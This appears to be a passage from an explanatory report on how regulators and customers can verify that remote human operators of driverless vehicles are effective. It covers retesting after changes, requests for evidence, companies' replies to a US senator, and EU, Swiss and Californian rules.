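Some changes make old evidence doubtful before any indicator moves. If the invented company opens in a new city on Monday, its monthly figures won't cover that city for weeks, and by then its vans will have passed many school buses there. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy treat some events as triggers in their own right, including changes to a vehicle's hardware, an unapproved software version and a camera that nobody has calibrated for six months.

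| Change in the invented fleet | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A software release that changes which questions vans ask | Handling times for Claim A, and answers to the new questions for Claim B |
| A new screen for operators | Claims B and C |
| A new city | All four claims, with local buses, road signs and emergency services |
| A new camera or type of van | Claims B, C and D |
| More vans per operator than in earlier tests | Claim A, and Claim B with several requests waiting |
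| A large group of new operators | Claims B and C for the newcomers |

US military policy on autonomous weapons takes a similar approach. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) quotes a directive under which each new or revised operating state gets whatever additional testing the department's operational test director requires. The directive also calls for monitoring to identify changes to the design or surroundings that require more tests. The guidebook itself recommends that testing after acceptance cover operators' workload and how well people and machines work together.

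For each change, somebody should list the claims it could affect and retest only those, because a company that repeated every test after every minor update would either stop updating its software or stop taking the tests seriously. If the list is empty, a second person should check the reasoning, since the designer who moved the camera view probably thought the change was cosmetic. *Defeater Cards* (2026) suggests recording in advance which events could undermine a claim and how often they are likely to occur. Frequent events, such as software releases, may justify automatic checks or a quicker review.

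The company should run these tests before the change reaches the whole fleet. Operators can answer 59 prompts on a new screen in a simulator within a day or two. The company can then introduce the screen at one desk, with the old version ready to restore, and plant extra tests there. It should keep that desk's results separate, because one desk out of six could do very badly and barely change the monthly average.

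## What an outside reviewer should ask to see

A regulator, an auditor or a customer usually sees only the results that a company chooses to show. Suppose a supermarket is considering hiring the invented fleet, and the company's brochure claims that operators "successfully resolve" 99% of requests for help. The supermarket cannot tell from this whether operators answered in time or correctly. It has to ask for the records behind the figure and choose the dates and samples itself.

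### Seven requests

A reviewer should get the claims before any results. Otherwise the company can look at the results and then choose claims that they support.

| Request | What a good answer contains | What an inadequate answer looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The claims | The safety case as it stood before the period under review, with time budgets, conditions and thresholds | A statement that trained staff support the fleet at all times |
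| 2. Raw counts with denominators | Numbers of requests, answers, withdrawn requests and wrong answers, by type and month | A percentage with no definition of success |
| 3. Full distributions | Every pickup, answer and handover time, including unfinished cases | An average |
| 4. Dismissed alerts | The complete list, with saved video, from which the reviewer draws a sample | A few examples picked by the company |
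| 5. Failed tests | Every first attempt, with recordings of the failures | A pass rate, or a statement that all operators hold a certificate |
| 6. Staffing by hour | Operators free to take requests, vehicles in service and requests, for each hour | The number of operators employed |
| 7. Decisions after each breach | What happened, who decided what and when, and the results of later tests | An assurance that the company investigates every incident |

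Reviewers need each operator to have the same code in the request log, the test results and the rota, so that they can compare the three without needing operators' names.

Averages are not enough. For example, the invented fleet meets Claim A with six operators constantly on duty, but having four operators half the time and eight the other half also averages six. With that schedule, if requests arrive at a constant rate, about 18% of them wait more than 60 seconds, and Claim A allows only 5%.

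The outside reviewer can draw 59 dismissed alerts at random from those the company's own reviewers judged harmless and have an independent person judge them again. If that person agrees every time, the outside reviewer can be 95% confident that the same person would disagree about fewer than 5% of the rest. The arithmetic is the same as for the 59 tests of Claim B.

A reviewer should also question a perfect record. Operators in the invented fleet normally get 2% of the 100 dangerous test scenes wrong each month. One month without a failure is unremarkable, but three in a row would happen by luck only about once in 430 times. The operators may have improved, the tests may have become too easy, or somebody may be leaving failures out. Similarly, if ten independent indicators each have a 1.5% chance of a false signal every month, the chance of two years without one is only about 3%. A company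 that reports no signals in that time should let the reviewer recalculate an indicator.

A reviewer with only a day could pick one busy date and recalculate Claim A from the vehicles' logs. If the result differs from the company's figure, the company has to explain why before the reviewer relies on its other figures. If the company admits that it does not record something, the reviewer can at least make recording it a condition of the permit or contract.

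### What seven companies told the Senate

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote assistance sessions took place, for example per mile or per trip, and in what share of them human input changed the vehicle's plan. According to his office, none of the seven disclosed how often their remote staff intervene.

The companies gave various reasons. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, said that the frequency varies and that operational details are proprietary (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). It offered a private briefing. May Mobility said that its rate changes as the technology improves and that, without a standard way of counting, such figures are not comparable and could mislead. Waymo called the data a trade secret and the raw number of requests "not material" to understanding how its system performs. Nuro cited security,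 privacy and confidentiality. Tesla left the question out of its reply and said that some answers would reveal trade secrets. Motional and Zoox gave no specific reason.

May Mobility has a point about comparability. Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before anyone answers. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles and sends 10,000 requests, but withdraws 9,000 of them. The company could accurately report either ten requests per 1,000 miles or one, depending on whether it counts the withdrawn ones. Publishing separate counts of requests sent, requests answered and answers that changed the vehicle's plan would address this. Even without a common definition, a reviewer can follow one company's figures over time.

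Trade secrecy is a reason to keep figures from competitors, but a regulator can read them in confidence, and a customer can sign a confidentiality agreement. Waymo must have the figures, because it said in its reply that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing.

Most of the companies also stress that remote staff only advise and that the vehicle makes the final decision. A wrong answer harms nobody if the vehicle rejects it, but in the Austin school bus case the car followed the wrong answer. A reviewer should therefore ask how many wrong answers remote staff gave and how many of those the vehicles rejected.

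The frequency of requests is a poor measure of safety by itself. A car set to be cautious may request help when it could have managed alone, and a company could halve the rate by setting its cars to request help less often. The number of requests is useful mainly for calculating the share that received wrong answers. Ten wrong answers in 1,000 requests would be alarming, while ten in a million might be excellent.

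The one figure Motional provided is that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. Motional attributes the fall to better lane changing and avoidance. That may well be right, but the percentages do not show whether operators have less work. If total interactions had grown from 1,000 to 15,000, about 900 would have concerned static obstacles in each period.

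Senator Markey also asked for details of any crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Only Motional answered directly, reporting none. Waymo withheld its answer as confidential, five weeks after the Austin case. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote assistance and is working on legislation.

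### What Aurora's reply establishes

Aurora described in some detail how it manages its remote assistants but reported no results. The senator had asked about practices and how the company measures performance, so the lack of results isn't evidence of poor performance, though it leaves a reviewer with a lot to ask.

Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between four days on with three off and three days on with four off. They leave their desks during breaks. Assistants at May Mobility work for just under seven hours a day, with ten minutes' rest after every 75 minutes, and Tesla's typically spend seven and a half hours at the desk. Long shifts are not necessarily worse, since they mean fewer handovers between operators, and Aurora's assistants may have few requests to answer. A reviewer could check whether long shifts hurt performance by comparing errors and answer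 times in the second hour of a shift with those in the eleventh, separately for day and night shifts.

To manage fatigue, Aurora provides training, time off and a way to report tiredness without retaliation, but it did not disclose how many people have used the reporting procedure. If nobody has, assistants may be well rested, or they may not want to leave a colleague to cover for them. The reviewer should ask how many reports were made and how often a replacement was available at 4 a.m.

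Aurora starts recording when an assistant opens the remote assistance tool and links the recording to that assistant, so it should be able to reconstruct what the assistant saw and did. The recording cannot show how long the truck waited before the session began, so the reviewer also needs the truck's log. Aurora's protocols require a safety analysis after a crash during an active session. If an assistant gives bad advice and closes the session, and the truck crashes a minute later, this rule as Aurora describes it might not apply. The reviewer should ask whether the company also examines sessions that ended shortly before a crash.

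Interiano writes that when assistants make errors, Aurora follows "human error investigative frameworks" and may change its tools or processes. This is sensible, because errors can have causes beyond the individual. To judge whether it works, a reviewer would need to know how many errors Aurora found, how it found them, what it changed and whether the same errors became rarer.

An independent audit can have the same limitation. Waymo says that in 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of its remote assistance sites and confirmed that its policies and practices followed an industry guide. This is better evidence than Waymo's own description because an outsider watched the work. But Waymo's reply includes no error rates from the audit, so a reader cannot tell how often the remote assistants were right.

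### What the rules require

A law can require a company to have an operator or to show that the operator is effective. A company can meet the first duty with a rota and training certificates, but it needs results to meet the second. The rules below mostly impose the first duty and only partly impose the second.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Having an operator | Showing that the operator is effective |
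|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk rules not yet in application | Systems must allow human oversight, and users must assign competent people to it | Makers must monitor performance after sale, but there is no pass mark for operators |
| Swiss ordinance | In force since March 2025 | An operator in Switzerland must monitor driverless vehicles in real time | No standard compulsory training |
| California's rules | Adopted in April 2026, with some parts phased in | Remote staff must meet requirements on qualifications and training | The safety case must cover response times and include indicators |
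| US defence guidebook | Guidance for military systems, published in 2025 | Not a legal duty | Recommends testing how people respond to alerts |

The EU AI Act comes close to requiring that human oversight be effective. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems ("deployers") to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system works. Article 72 requires makers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. None of these articles specifies how often an overseer must catch an error.

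The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, reports that stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 and those built into products until 2 August 2028.

Even then, the Act will mostly not apply directly to a delivery van, because road vehicles belong to a group of products with their own safety laws. In the amending law, the European Union explains that those laws will "in due course" include requirements matching the Act's, including human oversight. Machinery has now joined this group. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the machinery rules have until August 2028 to take over the Act's requirements on human oversight and on monitoring after sale. The requirements to be taken over do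 not include Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, so a company that operates a driverless warehouse truck may not have those duties. A reviewer should find out which law covers the machine before citing the AI Act.

Switzerland most clearly requires an operator. In *When no one is behind the wheel*, Sauvain interviewed two researchers who led a study of the minimum requirements for remote operation. They explain that the ordinance treats a person who drives a vehicle remotely as its driver, and that Swiss law requires no standard training. They recommend compulsory certificates and regular refresher courses. Somebody has to watch each driverless vehicle in real time, but attention fades during uneventful monitoring, so a person at a screen is weak evidence that anyone would notice a problem.

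California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), in the wording put out for comment in January 2026, requires more evidence. A company's safety case must include indicators, and for driverless vehicles it must describe what triggers a request for assistance, the response times, the information that assistants receive and how the company trains them. The company must give average and maximum network delays and describe how it tested its operations with those delays. It must also give examples of safety incidents it has detected and how it dealt with them, which covers part of the seventh request.

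California asks only for a "broad summary" of how remote assistance starts, including response times, and the definition of a safety case sets no minimum for correct answers. A company could describe its response times accurately and still have assistants who are often wrong. In a December 2025 draft, California DMV (2025) applied the requirements for remote staff to both test fleets and fleets in regular service. The state adopted the rules on 28 April 2026, so a reviewer should work from the adopted wording, which may differ in detail from these drafts.

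The Department of Defense's guidebook is the most demanding about evidence, although it is "not a directive" and does not cover commercial vehicles. It warns that questionnaires are not enough to evaluate how people and machines work together, and that reaction time and accuracy may not be enough either. If a person supervises a system and can step in, the guidebook recommends testing whether the system alerts the person to anomalies and whether the person responds effectively. It also recommends allowing for stress, workload and fatigue.

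An example in the guidebook supports a separate review. After an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network had been through the compulsory safety processes, a team of experts analysed it again before flight tests. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. In some cases, the procedure for passing control between the person and the machine was ambiguous.

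The US nuclear guidance goes further in one respect, by calling for plants to show after a change that people still perform as the safety analysis assumed. Other lawmakers could adopt this approach without setting a single pass mark for every industry. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar proposal for AI, which would require evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do it. They also warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A reviewer should therefore ask for a demonstration that the operator's controls change what a vehicle does.

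### How results can look better than practice

A company can produce misleading results without falsifying anything, sometimes unintentionally, and most easily by changing a definition. Suppose operators in the invented fleet open 9,200 of 10,000 requests on time, so Claim A fails at 92%. The company then reclassifies 400 of the late requests as "cancelled" because the vans stopped waiting, and excludes them from the total. The on-time rate is now 9,200 of 9,600, or 96%, and the claim passes.

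Official definitions can leave out important cases too. California's January text defines a "vehicle immobilization" as a stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes and then drives away by itself on an assistant's advice does not seem to count. At most 63 of Waymo's 1,593 long stops in the San Francisco blackout would qualify, because the rest ended with the car driving on by itself. The definition is reasonable for counting recoveries, but it would be a poor measure of how often cars block the road. To check for this problem, a reviewer should ask when each definition changed and recalculate the figures before and after the change in the same way.

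Testing at quiet hours can raise a score just as easily. Suppose the invented fleet's operators are right about 99% of safety-critical prompts when the room is quiet and 90% when it is busy, and that 60% of real prompts arrive in busy periods. Their true accuracy is

0.4 × 99% + 0.6 × 90% = 93.6%,

which fails Claim B. If only 10% of the tests take place in busy periods, the measured accuracy is 98.1%. Even if the company avoids busy periods for safety, the reviewer should compare the times and queue lengths of the tests with those of real prompts and weight the results to match, using simulator results if there are too few busy-hour tests.

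The choice of operators matters as much as the choice of hours. Suppose 24 of the invented company's 30 operators take the tests and get 98% right. The other six are new, work mostly at night and handle 30% of the requests. If those six would get 85% right, accuracy across all requests is about 94%, and Claim B fails again. The reviewer can find untested operators by comparing the operator codes in the test results with those in the request log, and should then choose who takes the next round of tests.

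Operators can also drop out of the figures after a mistake. Waymo says in its reply that assistants who make mistakes lose their certification at once and need remedial training before they return. This may protect passengers, but a test of the assistants certified on a given day would leave out those who had just failed. The reviewer should ask for everyone's first attempts, including those of people who have since left. Tesla says that it audits "selected sessions" every week and help requests at random. Random audits are much better evidence of typical performance, so the reviewer should ask which results come from each kind of audit.

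If bonuses depend mainly on speed, operators have a reason to open requests early and answer them carelessly. Waymo assesses its assistants on correctness and handling time, and Motional looks at completed interactions and how long agents take to connect and resolve a request. Measuring time is reasonable, because a waiting vehicle may be blocking the road, and nothing in either company's reply suggests that its staff rush.

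The full distribution of times often shows when operators are opening requests just to meet a target. Suppose operators in the invented fleet open 900 requests after 55 to 60 seconds and only 40 after 60 to 65 seconds. Without a target, the two numbers would probably be similar, so these operators are likely to be opening requests just to meet it. The reviewer should check how long those vans then waited for an answer, how many answers came before the video had loaded, and how often the same van asked again within two minutes. It also helps to check whether the bonus scheme rewards meeting the target.
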